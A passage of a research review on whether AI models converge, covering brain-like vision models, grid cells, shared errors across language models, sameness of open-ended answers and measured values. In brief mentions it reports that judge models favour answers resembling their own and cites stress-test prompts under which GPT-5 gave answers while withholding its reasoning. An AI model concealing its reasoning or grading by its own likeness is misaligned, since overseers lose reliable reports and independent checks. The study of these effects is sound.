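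Retraining can separate some of these causes. In *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*, Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025) trained three copies of one vision model without labels, each on 10 million images. One learned from everyday pictures, including Instagram posts and street views, another from satellite images, and the third from microscope images of cells. The copy trained on everyday pictures became the most brain-like.

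All three collections show the same physical world, so a network does not learn the brain's way of representing pictures from just any part of nature. That representation depends on what the world looks like to a creature of our size or on what people like to photograph, and this experiment doesn't separate the two. Raugel and colleagues also tested their largest model before training. Its average correlation with brain activity was already 0.03, compared with 0.09 after training, so about a third of the final score required no learning.

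### The dispute over grid cells

Grid cells seemed to offer a cleaner case. These neurons fire at regularly spaced points as an animal moves, forming a triangular pattern across the floor. Several groups trained networks to track position from speed and direction, and found artificial neurons with similar patterns. The networks used no human text or photographs, so brains and networks seemed to have developed the same solution to navigation.

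Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete challenged this in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (2022). They trained more than 11,000 networks with different designs and settings. Most learned to track position, but few developed grid cells. Whether they did depended heavily on how the researchers encoded the correct position during training. Grid cells appeared when networks were trained to reproduce the activity of simulated neurons that were excited near one location and suppressed in a ring around it. Networks trained to output plain coordinates could track position without grid cells.

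Some of the researchers behind the original networks replied that their theory had predicted which targets would produce grids, so failures with other targets were expected. That is a fair defence of the theory, but it implies that navigation alone is not enough to produce grids. Unless brains use the same kind of target for independent reasons, the likeness between the networks and brains comes from the researchers' choice of target. Neuroscientists already knew what grid cells looked like, and were more likely to keep and publish a design that produced them.

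### Models that predict the effects of actions

A world model predicts how a scene will change after an action, such as a push. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, built seven world models for five simulated tasks, including navigating a maze and moving a rope. Each model used a different ready-made vision network with fixed weights. A second network, the predictor, learned to forecast the vision network's next output.

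The researchers compared each predictor's neighbour lists with those of one reference model. After the first pass through the training data, the predictors were mostly less alike than the vision networks that supplied their inputs, but by the tenth pass their similarity had often risen again. The predictors had therefore become more alike by learning to forecast the same scenes, not simply by copying a similarity already present in their inputs.

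This happened mainly when the vision network was a transformer. A predictor that received its input from ResNet, an older convolutional design, stayed unlike the others. It planned poorly in most tasks, but in the maze it succeeded 76% of the time, slightly more often than three predictors (72–74%) that were much more similar to the reference. The type of vision network therefore seems to affect similarity for reasons other than performance, although these networks also differed in how they were trained.

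Li and colleagues then joined the first half of one predictor to the second half of another, with small trained adapters in between. A combination of two strong models succeeded 90% of the time in the maze and 62% in a harder task with a wall. Another combination succeeded 74% of the time in the maze but only 2% in the wall task, so the learned parts were nearly interchangeable between some models but not others.

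These models had the same simulators, training objective and predictor design, so they are closely related by the standards of this section. The experiment is good evidence that a shared task can make models with different starting points converge, but much weaker evidence that unrelated systems would develop the same representation.

### Human instruments and the chemist's reply

A sceptic can accept all these similarities and argue that networks are converging on the human-scale world as human instruments record it, rather than on reality itself. Cameras capture the light that people see, satellites photograph places that people want to map, and databases of molecules contain what chemists found worth studying. Combining such sources gives a broader record, but people still decided what to measure and how. Notational conventions, such as base ten, also affect what models learn.

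The sceptic can add that useful concepts depend on scale. Temperature, for example, is a property of a gas but not of a single molecule. A system that observed only molecules might therefore organise its knowledge differently from one that observed only weather, and both could be right.

One could reply that chlorine and bromine behave alike because of how their outer electrons are arranged, regardless of human conventions. SMILES and PBE are human inventions, but models trained on SMILES strings and models trained on PBE calculations still group small molecules in similar ways. These tools affect which chemical facts get recorded without creating those facts.

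The reply is convincing for broad patterns such as the groups of the periodic table, which persist across different architectures and datasets and, as far as has been tested, different functionals. It is less convincing for details, where force models often disagree, and for human-like vision, which depends on the kind of pictures a network is trained on. The sceptic is also right that broad agreement on familiar molecules does not guarantee agreement elsewhere.

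Astronomy could provide a further test, since galaxies do not depend on human categories. In *The Platonic Universe*, Duraphe, Smith and colleagues compared how models represent galaxies in images and in spectra, which record how much light arrives at each wavelength. The representations were generally more similar in larger models. In a later version of the project, Borrell, Dillmann and colleagues propose checking the representations against physical properties that astronomers already use. This can detect cases in which all the models agree but have missed something important. In chemistry, the equivalent would be to compare existing force models with a model trained only on laboratory measurements.

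| Systems compared | What they still share | Likeness that remains |
|---|---|---|
| String models and force models | The test molecules and chemists' choice of what to study | Similar neighbours among small molecules |
| Force models | Mostly PBE calculations, overlapping datasets and some designs | Groups of the periodic table, with much less agreement on detail |
| Force models on unfamiliar molecules | Gaps in training data, and often architecture | Nearly the same incomplete information |
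| Brains and vision models | Photographs that people took, and sometimes human labels | A modest link with performance (0.31 after controlling for size) |
| Brains and language models | Human text and captions | A stronger link with performance (0.54 after controlling for size) |
| Grid cells in animals and networks | The task, and targets that researchers designed | Grids with some targets but not others |
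| World models | Simulators, objective and predictor design | Similar neighbours, mainly when the vision network is a transformer |
| Models of galaxies | The sky, telescopes and some general-purpose designs | Similarity that generally rises with model size |

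## Reading shared mistakes and shared answers

Outsiders can compare a language model's answers with those of other models even when the model is closed. Shared wrong answers are more informative than shared right ones, because the truth can explain why two models are both right but not why they make the same mistake. Two models that name Canberra as the capital of Australia may have learned it from different pages. But if both give 1887 as the opening year of an obscure bridge that opened in 1878, they probably learned the date from the same page or copies of it.

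Scholars use the same reasoning to reconstruct the history of old manuscripts. When no original survives, they look for errors that some of the copies share. A shared correct reading is weak evidence of descent, because any careful copyist would preserve it. But if two manuscripts lack the same line, and the sentence makes no sense without it, both probably descend from a copy that was missing it.

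A well-known exception is the kind of error that any copyist might make. When two nearby lines end with the same word, a copyist's eye can jump from the first to the second and skip the text between them. Two copyists in different countries can make this slip at the same place, so editors give such errors little weight.

### Tempting wrong answers

Unrelated models can also make the same mistakes on multiple-choice questions because some wrong options are more attractive than others. If a question has three equally attractive wrong options, two unrelated models that both get it wrong will choose the same one a third of the time. If one option attracts 76% of the errors and the others 12% each, the models will agree 61% of the time (0.76² + 0.12² + 0.12²).

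Examiners write wrong options to be plausible, and the same options may mislead both people and models. *LLMs Struggle to Measure What Distinguishes Students of Different Proficiency Levels* (2026) compared the wrong options that models and people chose on 502 reading questions. The models' choices gave some indication of which options people found attractive.

Yes-or-no questions are worse, since two wrong answers always match. In *The Digital Afterlife of Empires*, Fukui (2026) asked models from four companies 3,000 such questions about the world's writing systems. All four models were wrong on 172, which Fukui attributes to their shared training text. But in 75 of these, the models wrongly answered yes when asked whether a script had a religious use. That is a natural guess about an ancient script, so unrelated models could make it too. The models' error patterns also matched across the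 other nine kinds of question, which is some further evidence that the models are similar but doesn't show why.

Researchers can also set the chance level too low. *ADAGE* (2026), a test of how well models understand proverbs, reports the share of wrong answers that fall on the most popular wrong option. In Amharic, which the models barely understood, this share was above 0.50, and the paper compares it with 0.33 for an even spread. But even when models guess at random, the most popular of three options almost always gets more than a third of the answers. Its share would average 0.63 with three models and 0.49 with ten.

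Some models also tend to answer with one particular letter. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (2026) found three models that gave the same letter in more than half of their replies. Two models that both tend to answer B will share wrong answers on any subject. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) controls for this by shuffling each model's wrong answers, which preserves its tendency to give certain letters. In the study's comparison of GPT-4.1 with a Claude model, there were only 12 questions that both got wrong, too few for a significant result.

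### Shared errors on two leaderboards

The largest study of shared errors is *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, by Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025). They used the published answers of 349 models to 12,032 questions on a Hugging Face leaderboard, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions on Helm, a Stanford University leaderboard. For every pair of models, they calculated how often the two chose the same wrong answer on the questions both got wrong.

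On Helm, where each question has three wrong options, pairs agreed 60% of the time on average, against one third by chance. On Hugging Face, where most questions have nine wrong options, they agreed 42% of the time, against 13% by chance. Every pair on Hugging Face and 97.5% of pairs on Helm agreed more often than expected by chance.

Kim and colleagues then used a regression, which estimates the effect of each factor while holding the others fixed. The accuracy rows below combine three of the regression's terms, one for each model's accuracy and one for the two accuracies together. A standard deviation is a typical distance from the average.

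| Difference between pairs | Change in agreement, Hugging Face (percentage points) | Change in agreement, Helm (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same company | +6.6 | +2.2 |
| Same architecture | +7.6 | Not tested |
| Both models one standard deviation more accurate than average | +5.0 | +13.6 |
| Both models one standard deviation less accurate than average | −0.4 | −8.3 |

More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. On Helm, this effect was much larger than that of a shared company, but the researchers could not control for architecture there because many developers don't disclose it. The effect of accuracy was less simple on Hugging Face, where two weak models agreed about as often as an average pair, and pairs of one strong and one weak model agreed least.

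Some of the effect of architecture is probably due to inheritance, because many models on the Hugging Face leaderboard started from another developer's weights. The regression's margins of error are also probably too small, because it treats all 60,726 pairs of Hugging Face models as independent observations even though each model appears in 348 of them.

On Helm, Google's text-unicorn and palmyra-x-v3, from the company Writer, were both wrong on roughly 3,100 questions, about 22% of the total. They chose the same wrong answer on all but about four of these (99.87% agreement). For comparison, two Meta models with a known relationship agreed on 97% of their joint errors. Kim and colleagues know of no public statement that text-unicorn and palmyra-x-v3 are related. Tempting wrong options can't explain near-perfect agreement across thousands of questions. The most likely explanations are shared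 weights or a mistake in the leaderboard's records, and neither would be evidence about convergence.

### Why accurate models share more errors

The effect of accuracy seems to support the Platonic hypothesis, since it suggests that better models become more alike even in their mistakes. The structure of the world could produce this effect. Suppose a question asks for the kinetic energy of a 2 kg ball moving at 3 m/s. The right answer is 9 joules, and the wrong options include 18, which you get if you forget to halve the result. A model that knows no physics may choose any option, while one that knows most of the formula will probably choose 18. Two models with the same partial knowledge can then make the same mistake because of how the subject works.

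Shared training data could have the same effect. A more capable model learns more of what its corpus contains, including false claims that appear on many websites. If two companies train on the same pages, their best models may both learn falsehoods that their weaker models missed.

The third possibility is that accurate models share errors because the questions they still get wrong mostly have very tempting options or a faulty answer key. If the key is wrong for 3% of the questions, it could account for up to 7.5% of the apparent errors of a model with a recorded error rate of 40%, and up to 30% for a model with a rate of 10%. Two accurate models will agree on the questions with a wrong key because both are right. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure does not account for differences in difficulty or for wrong answers that are nearly correct.

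Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a different measure. Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions, so raw agreement makes accurate models look alike. Their measure subtracts the agreement expected from accuracy alone:

(observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

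The measure also uses the probability a model gives to every option, not just its final choice. Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. Models in the more accurate groups were more similar to one another. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions than on easy ones, so the researchers conclude that difficulty is not a major cause of the trend.

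That is useful evidence against the third explanation, but it doesn't rule it out. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that a mixture of easy and hard questions can by itself make models appear similar. Suppose half the questions on a test are so easy that every model gets them right, and half are so hard that each model has an independent 50% chance. Each model scores 75%. If we ignore difficulty, we would expect two unrelated models to both be right or both be wrong on 62.5% of questions, but they actually match on 75%. The formula above then gives a similarity of 0.33, although neither model influenced the other.

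The trend also doesn't appear on every test. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) gave 12 models questions with a misleadingly prominent detail. The five most similar pairs all came from a cluster of weaker open models, while Claude Opus 4.7 appeared in all five of the least similar pairs. But similarity here was the number of questions both models failed divided by the number at least one failed. Two unrelated models would score 33% if each failed half the questions, but 5% if each failed a tenth. The weaker models could therefore look more alike just because they fail more often.

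Questions without fixed options avoid the problem of tempting answers. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked small models to estimate quantities. On four sets of questions, different models' errors correlated at 0.41 to 0.83, or 0.40 to 0.69 after removing a general tendency linked to the size of the right answer. Errors in the answer keys were not the main cause, since removing suspect questions changed the average shared error by only about 5%. Models from the same family were not detectably more alike than others, which makes shared weights an unlikely explanation. Similar training text and the questions themselves both remain possible explanations.

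To separate the three explanations, researchers could first compare every pair of models on one fixed set of questions that nearly every model gets wrong. If accurate models still agreed more often, leftover questions would not explain the agreement. Researchers could then search open corpora for the shared wrong answers. An error that appears on many web pages suggests a common source. If an error appears on no pages but follows from partial knowledge of the subject, that suggests the models share it because of how the world is structured.

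### Forecasts and the effective number of models

Shared errors reduce the benefit of asking several models. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of a yes on 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus whose outcomes were already known. The error was the model's probability minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). The error correlations were 0.82 for GPT-4o and Claude, 0.75 for GPT-4o and Gemini, and 0.74 for Claude and Gemini. The mean was 0.77, or 0.78 after Spiro removed questions whose answers the models had probably learned in training. Earlier research on human forecasters typically found correlations of 0.1 to 0.3.

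A standard formula converts such correlations into an effective number of independent models. If n forecasts have errors of the same typical size, and every pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, then the variance of their average is (1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n times the variance of a single error. For independent errors, it would be 1/n. The correlated forecasts are therefore worth as much as this number of independent ones:

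n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) applied this formula to language models answering questions about common misconceptions. Copies of the same model, differing only in their random word choices, had an average error correlation of 0.68. Ten copies therefore count as 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.68), or about 1.4, independent forecasters.

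| Forecasters | n | ρ | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of one model | 10 | 0.68 | 1.4 |
| Different models | 10 | 0.40 | 2.2 |
| GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini | 3 | 0.78 | 1.2 |
| People with a typical correlation | 3 | 0.20 | 2.1 |

Adding more copies barely helps, because the effective number approaches 1/ρ as n grows, which is less than 1.5 when ρ is 0.68. In a simulated betting market, ten copies of a Llama model were right 67.6% of the time, slightly less often than one copy alone (70.2%).

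The formula measures how much averaging helps, not how many separate origins the models have. Suppose two people independently assign random probabilities to yes-or-no events, with a standard deviation of 0.2. If half the events happen, the two people's errors will have a correlation of 0.86, because both errors depend on the same unpredictable outcome. Spiro's correlations mean that averaging the three models' forecasts would remove little of the error. Since those correlations are lower than 0.86, they don't show that the models share a source.

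A better test would compare the forecasts separately for events that happened and events that did not, to remove the outcome's contribution. It should also include people forecasting the same events, since the human figure of 0.1 to 0.3 comes from other research. Spiro suggests overlapping text, similar post-training and the shared transformer design as possible causes, but did not try to separate them. All three models overestimated the chance of a yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. Before ChatGPT, people's errors on the site followed a similar pattern across five topics. Spiro takes this as a sign that the models learned human biases, though five topics are too few for much confidence.

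The cause of a shared mistake determines whether more models would help. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) distinguishes errors that come from the sample of training data from errors that come from randomness in training. Suppose a group makes up 0.1% of the population. A random sample of 1,000 people has a 37% chance of containing nobody from that group. If five models all learn from one sample that lacks the group, retraining them with new random seeds will not supply the missing information. If each model learns from its own random sample, the chance that all five samples lack the group is 0.7%.

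Shared errors are also a problem when one model grades another. Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as judge overrated less accurate models because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. Goel and colleagues found that nine judges all gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even after controlling for accuracy. Using a judge from another company therefore does not necessarily provide an independent check.

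### Sameness in open-ended answers

Many requests have no right answer, so researchers can't use errors to measure similarity. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang, Chai and colleagues asked 25 models 100 open-ended questions, 50 times each. As in the *LLM DNA* study, they used a program to convert the answers into lists of numbers, then scored how similar the lists were, with 1 as a perfect match. Different models' answers to the same question had average scores of 0.71 to 0.82, while answers to unrelated questions scored 0.1 to 0.2.

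Some answers shared whole phrases. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both began a description of phone cases with "Elevate your iPhone with our". When asked for a metaphor about time, most models compared it to a river. The researchers plotted these metaphors on a two-dimensional map and described two main clusters, one about rivers and a smaller one about weavers. They suggest that shared data or AI-written training text may explain the similarities, but leave the cause open.

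Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the metaphor experiment with 15 models and re-examined answers from 43 of the original study's models. Their results did not support the claim that the answers form two clusters. A two-dimensional map captured only 25–41% of the variation in the new answers, and three clustering methods all found more than two groups. When a language model labelled what each answer compared time to, 80.5% of the new answers mentioned a river and 13.6% a weaver, compared with 90.2% and 3.3% of the original answers. The models therefore had one dominant metaphor and many uncommon ones. A later version of *Artificial Hivemind* describes the clusters more cautiously, as two prominent regions of the map.

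Schaeffer and colleagues also objected to the baseline, which compared answers to unrelated questions. Those answers differ in topic, vocabulary and format, so almost any two answers to the same question will be more similar. The researchers instead compared answers to the same question that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs scored above 0.8, the threshold for strong similarity. In the original study, 61% of pairs passed that threshold, even with a setting meant to increase variety. That is two to three times the rate for different ideas, so some similarity remains, but much of the original effect comes from answering the same question.

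Another of the original measurements is hard to interpret. Jiang and colleagues found that the 50 most similar answers to a question came from about eight of the 25 models on average. That number would be one if every model wrote in its own distinct way, and about 22 if the answers carried no trace of which model wrote them. Eight is closer to one, but nobody knows what number to expect from 25 people.

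Neither study has human answers to the same questions, which is the main gap. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so the models may be repeating a common human answer rather than giving a narrower range of answers than people would. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online but suspected that language models had written most of them. Kim and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Wenger and Kenett that compared models with people on creativity tests and found that the models' answers resembled one another much more than people's did. Such comparisons need care. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) criticises an earlier study for comparing two runs of a single model with two different people.

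### What post-training adds

Post-training seems to make a model's answers less varied. Begin and colleagues studied preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of answers to make the preferred one more likely. They used Tulu 3, an open model that the Allen Institute for AI released at several stages of post-training. Both the smaller and larger versions had already learned from example conversations. During preference training, the error correlation between copies of the smaller version rose from 0.56 to 0.80, and between copies of the larger version from 0.47 to 0.75. The correlation was 0.36 for a Llama model with pretraining alone and 0.65 for Meta's fully post-trained version.

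A third comparison showed a larger rise, from 0.18 to 0.64, but the model was right only 54% of the time before preference training. That is close to guessing, and guesses correlate little with one another, so the Tulu results are more reliable. They also fit an earlier finding by Kirk and colleagues, which Schaeffer and colleagues cite, that training on human feedback reduces variety compared with training on examples alone.

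However, all of these correlations are between copies of one model, so they don't show that post-training makes different companies' models more alike. Suppose two models each compare time to a river in half their answers and to a thief in the other half. After post-training, one always chooses the river and the other always chooses the thief. Each model now gives the same answer every time, but the two never agree. If both had learned to choose the river, they would always agree.

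The best available evidence on different companies' models comes from Goel and colleagues, who found that the link between accuracy and similarity was stronger in models trained to follow instructions. This suggests that post-training makes models more alike, as one would expect if developers reward similar answers or use the same graded examples. But the two groups of models may also differ in other ways. A more direct test would give base models from several companies the same preference training and measure how much the companies' models agree before and after.

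Post-training also does not remove the less common answers. Schaeffer and colleagues asked their 15 models for metaphors on 12 topics, then repeated the request with different wording. The most common idea's share of classifiable answers fell from 48% to about 35% when the prompt asked the models to write as a poet known for unexpected imagery, or to avoid what most language models would write. The number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly, so the new wording mainly spread the answers more evenly. Because the models produce other metaphors when asked, the river's dominance reflects their defaults rather than a limit on what they can produce.

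## Testing whether values converge, and why

A model's usual advice, like its usual metaphor, is a default. A model that normally recommends honesty can still write a convincing speech for a swindler. To predict text by all kinds of people, a model has to represent values it does not follow. Post-training then influences which values guide its own answers. Two models could therefore represent the same values and still behave differently.

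Researchers use the word "values" for three things. Stated preferences are what a model says it prefers when asked. Choices in dilemmas are the actions it selects in a described situation. Conduct is how it behaves while carrying out a request or task, especially under pressure.

### Stated preferences, dilemmas and conduct

Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, compared the stated preferences of ten models, five from US companies and five from Chinese ones, with the models' choices in dilemmas. They used the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten basic values: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism (concern for all people and for nature). They measured stated preferences with a standard questionnaire. For the dilemmas, they turned 3,000 requests for advice on Reddit into 15,000 questions,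 each with four actions that expressed different values.

A model's stated values predicted its choices poorly, with an average correlation of only 0.32, compared with 0.41 for people. The models did understand the values. When the researchers named a value and asked for the action that best expressed it, four models chose correctly 88.7% of the time on average.

In the dilemmas, every pair of models had a correlation of at least 0.99, while pairs of people ranged from −0.79 to 0.98. This is weaker evidence of convergence than it looks, because the method exaggerates the contrast. Each person answered about 107 scored questions, while most models answered all 15,000. If someone chooses a value in 10% of their answers, chance will typically shift that figure by about 3 percentage points over 107 answers, but only about 0.2 points over 15,000. People would therefore look more varied than the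 models even if they all had the same values.

The correlations also compare only ten totals per model. Two models could each choose the benevolent action in 20% of dilemmas without ever choosing it in the same one. And the average person's choices correlated with the average model's at 0.99, so perhaps some of the options were better advice. A more informative measure would be how often two models choose the same action in the same dilemma, compared with how often two people do.

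Asking a model to select an action from a list still doesn't show how it acts. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) tested one leading model from each of six developers with prompts that pushed them to compromise their trained values or reveal reasoning they normally keep private. GPT-5 gave the answer but withheld its reasoning in 99 of 100 such cases, while the other five models never did so in 500 cases. GPT-5's behavior may reflect a company rule more than a value, but a questionnaire would probably have missed this difference between the models.

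### How Utility Engineering measures values

The best-known claim that AI values converge comes from Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty and an asteroid devastating the Earth. They asked each model which of two events it would prefer and required it to answer "A" or "B". They usually asked each question ten times and presented the events in both orders, because some models keep choosing the same letter when they have no preference.

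There are 124,750 possible pairs of 500 events, too many to test, so a program selected pairs that seemed close in value and that the model had rarely compared.

The next step was to fit a utility function, which gives each event a number so that preferred events have higher numbers. Because models do not always give the same answer, the researchers treated each utility as varying around an average. The probability of choosing x over y is then

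Φ[(average of x − average of y) ÷ √(variance of x + variance of y)]

where Φ is the standard formula for converting a position on a bell curve into a probability. If x and y have averages of 1 and 0 and variances of 0.5 each, the model should choose x 84% of the time. If their averages are equal, it should choose x half the time. The fitting procedure looks for the averages and variances that best match the model's actual choices.

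The function fitted larger models better, and their preferences were also more consistent. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which the model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. Autenrieth (2026), in *How AI Systems Think About Education*, used the same method on GPT-5.1 with 144 classroom scenarios and found that 99.78% of sampled triples were consistent. But consistent preferences within a model do not make it similar to other models, since two people can each have consistent tastes that are opposite to the other's.

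Mazeika's team listed each model's 500 average utilities and calculated the cosine similarity between each pair of lists, using the same formula that PhyloLM applies to continuations. If one model gives three events utilities of 1, 0 and −1 and another gives them 1, −1 and 0, the similarity is 0.5. They plotted the similarities in a heat map, with models ordered by their scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. More capable models had more similar utilities. Among models with similar MMLU scores, utilities also varied less when the scores were high.

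Mazeika and colleagues hypothesize that models' values converge mainly because the models are pretrained on overlapping data. They report using 23 models for the core experiments, and their appendix lists 33 for most of the paper. All 33 had been post-trained as chat models, so the study cannot show whether pretraining made them alike.

### How much similarity to expect without shared values

The researchers compared some of their results with random utilities, but only to check that a model's preferences stayed consistent when the questions were reworded. Random numbers would be too weak a baseline for similarity between models, because almost any model that understands the questions will prefer $500,000 to $10 and a fall in poverty to an asteroid strike. If such obvious differences account for 80% of the variation in each of two models' utilities, and the rest is unrelated, the utilities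 will still have a correlation of 0.8.

A better test would leave out events on which nearly everyone agrees, or include people for comparison. The closest the study comes is having one model play US politicians. The model's versions of Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had a correlation of 0.98, compared with 0.13 for Sanders and Donald Trump. The measure can therefore distinguish between political opponents, at least as one model portrays them.

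The rise in similarity with capability may also have a simpler explanation, which is that small models answer less consistently. Random error in either model lowers the correlation between them:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(r₁ × r₂)

where r₁ and r₂ are each model's correlation with itself when researchers repeat the measurement. Suppose the true correlation between any two models is 0.9. If two small models each have a self-correlation of 0.5, their observed correlation will be 0.45. For two large models with self-correlations of 0.95, it will be 0.86. Similarity would appear to rise steeply with size although the models' underlying preferences were equally similar throughout.

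This effect probably explains some of the trend, since larger models in the study were more consistent. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini gave stable answers across seven languages and many rewordings. Researchers could repeat those checks on the smallest models and use the results to correct every similarity score.

A tendency to choose the middle of a scale can also make models look alike. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) compared models' answers for different countries with data on those countries' actual values. The models placed nearly all the countries near the middle of each scale. Two models with this tendency would get similar scores even if they had learned different things about values.

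### Changing the format of the question

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell argue in *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) that many measurements of AI values depend on the format of the test. They gave five leading models 180 survey questions, then reversed the order of the options or asked for a number instead of words. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often moved the average answer by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between people's answers in different countries. In another test, models chose between job applicants' cover letters written in different cultural styles. For some styles, the models' ratings changed considerably when they had to explain their reasoning first.

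Khan and colleagues also re-examined a widely discussed finding in *Utility Engineering* that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. They asked GPT-4o to compare lives in 11 countries and added a "No preference" option. GPT-4o chose that option every time. When they removed it, unequal preferences reappeared.

Mazeika's team partly answers this objection by presenting each pair of events in both orders and averaging the results. An indifferent model can keep choosing "A" when forced to choose, but the average then shows a 50% preference for each event. A preference that remains after averaging is therefore more than a habit of choosing one letter. But if it disappears when the model can decline to choose, it may only break ties and have little effect on the model's behavior.

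The result weakens the claim about the value of lives more than the claim about convergence, because Khan's team tested one model on one kind of comparison and calculated its preferences differently. Researchers could repeat the 500-event experiment with a neutral option to see whether similarity between models still rises with capability.

### Where models differ

In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for requests that models handle differently. They drew pairs of values from a list of 3,307 and had language models write requests that forced a choice between the two. In one, a user asks for a paragraph promising a company's board, without caveats, that moving to the cloud will halve computing costs. The researchers gave these requests to 12 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI and scored each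 answer from 0 (strongly against a value) to 6 (strongly in favour).

At least two of twelve models differed significantly on more than 220,000 of 300,000 requests, and most of the models diverged on more than 70,000. The larger figure is weaker evidence of disagreement than it seems, because twelve models make 66 pairs and a request counts if any one pair differs. The researchers also designed the requests to divide the models, so neither figure measures how often models disagree in ordinary use.

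For many values, the models differed by company. Claude models more often expressed ethical responsibility, Gemini models emotional depth, and OpenAI's models efficiency. For other values, such as business effectiveness, models from the same company differed widely. A Claude model identified the values in each answer, and the list of values came from Claude's conversations, so the method may be better at detecting values that Claude tends to express.

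In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found what they call a narrow core of values shared by advanced models. They gave 106 models 150,000 queries each and placed the answers on the same ten-value scale as those of about 95,000 people from the World Values Survey. The models clustered at the edge of the human range on a two-dimensional map.

The distances behind the map suggest more variety. ByteDance's Doubao 1.5 is 0.54 units from the average person, and Gemini 2.5 Pro is 1.51 units away. The two models must therefore be at least 0.97 units apart, which is more than the average distance between two people (0.53), even though both models belong to the supposedly narrow core.

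In *Value Portrait*, Han, Choi and colleagues (2025) found more similarity. They collected 520 replies to real requests and asked people how closely each reply matched their own thoughts. They kept the replies whose ratings were related to the raters' own values, so agreeing with one is evidence of holding a particular value. When 44 models rated the same replies, most had similar value profiles. Larger models had clearer priorities, while smaller ones scored about the same on every value.

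These three studies use the same ten values but rank them differently:

| Study | How it measures values | Values that models ranked highest |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | A questionnaire designed for people | Self-direction, universalism, benevolence |
| Han and colleagues | How closely replies match the model's "own thoughts" | Benevolence, security, self-direction |
| Zhang, Chen and colleagues | Survey questions set in 625 scenarios | Stimulation, in nine of the 12 models listed as closed |

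Some of this disagreement must come from method, because the studies tested some of the same models. Achievement ranked low for GPT-4o in Huang's questionnaire but was among its top three values in the 106-model study. The conflict between the stress tests and *Value Portrait* is less serious, because models can have similar priorities on average and still make different choices when two of those priorities conflict.

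### How many independent cases?

Counting models overstates the evidence for convergence, just as counting hoofed species would overstate how often hooves evolved. The 33 models in *Utility Engineering* come from only seven developers, and 23 of them are from Meta or Alibaba. In the stress tests, 10 of the 12 models come from Anthropic or OpenAI.

Huang's team has the best sample in this respect, with ten models from ten developers in two countries. The US and Chinese models made almost identical choices on average, so a developer's country evidently had little effect on the results. But models from different companies may still draw on the same sources. None of these studies compares models trained mainly on different languages. Mazeika's team translated its questions into seven languages, but this tested whether one model's preferences stayed stable, not whether models with different training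 agreed.

### Base models and post-training

If pretraining makes values converge, the similarity should already exist in base models, which have had no post-training. If it appears only after post-training, the examples and rewards used at that stage are a more likely cause.

There is good evidence that pretraining affects values. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) examined reward models, which score a language model's answers during post-training. Those built from Meta's Llama favoured words associated with agency, such as ability and independence, while those built from Google's Gemma favoured words associated with communion, such as warmth and friendship. The study found the same difference in the pretrained Llama and Gemma models. This supports the part of Mazeika's hypothesis that values form during pretraining, but the two companies' pretraining led to different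 values.

*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) followed four small Llama and Qwen models from the base model through post-training. The researchers asked the models 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion, and recorded whether each answer supported the position, opposed it or stayed neutral. They first trained each base model on example conversations from one of two public datasets, WildChat or Alpaca. WildChat contains conversations between people and OpenAI's chatbots, and Alpaca contains the examples used to train the Stanford chatbot of the same name.

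The choice of dataset made a large difference. On immigration, WildChat raised the smaller Llama model's probability of a neutral answer by 38 percentage points, mostly in the first tenth of training. Alpaca raised it by only 1 point but raised the probability of a supportive answer by 15. Training on WildChat made models from both families more neutral, probably because GPT-3.5, which wrote many of the dataset's answers, often avoided taking sides. Two companies' models can therefore become alike by learning from the same third model, much as preferences pass from teacher to student in distillation.

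Bhatia and colleagues conclude that later training on preferred and rejected answers usually changes a model's values little. Most of their measurements with a standard dataset fit this conclusion, but one method raised support for action on climate change by 27 points. The training had clearer effects when the researchers made the preferred and rejected answers express opposite values.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues compared base models with their post-trained versions more directly. In the Bloom and Llama families, post-training made each model's answers more consistent and shifted their average. Post-training moved Qwen's values almost straight towards the human average, but it moved the values of early Llama models in a quite different direction. Post-training can therefore make each model more predictable without making different companies' models more alike.

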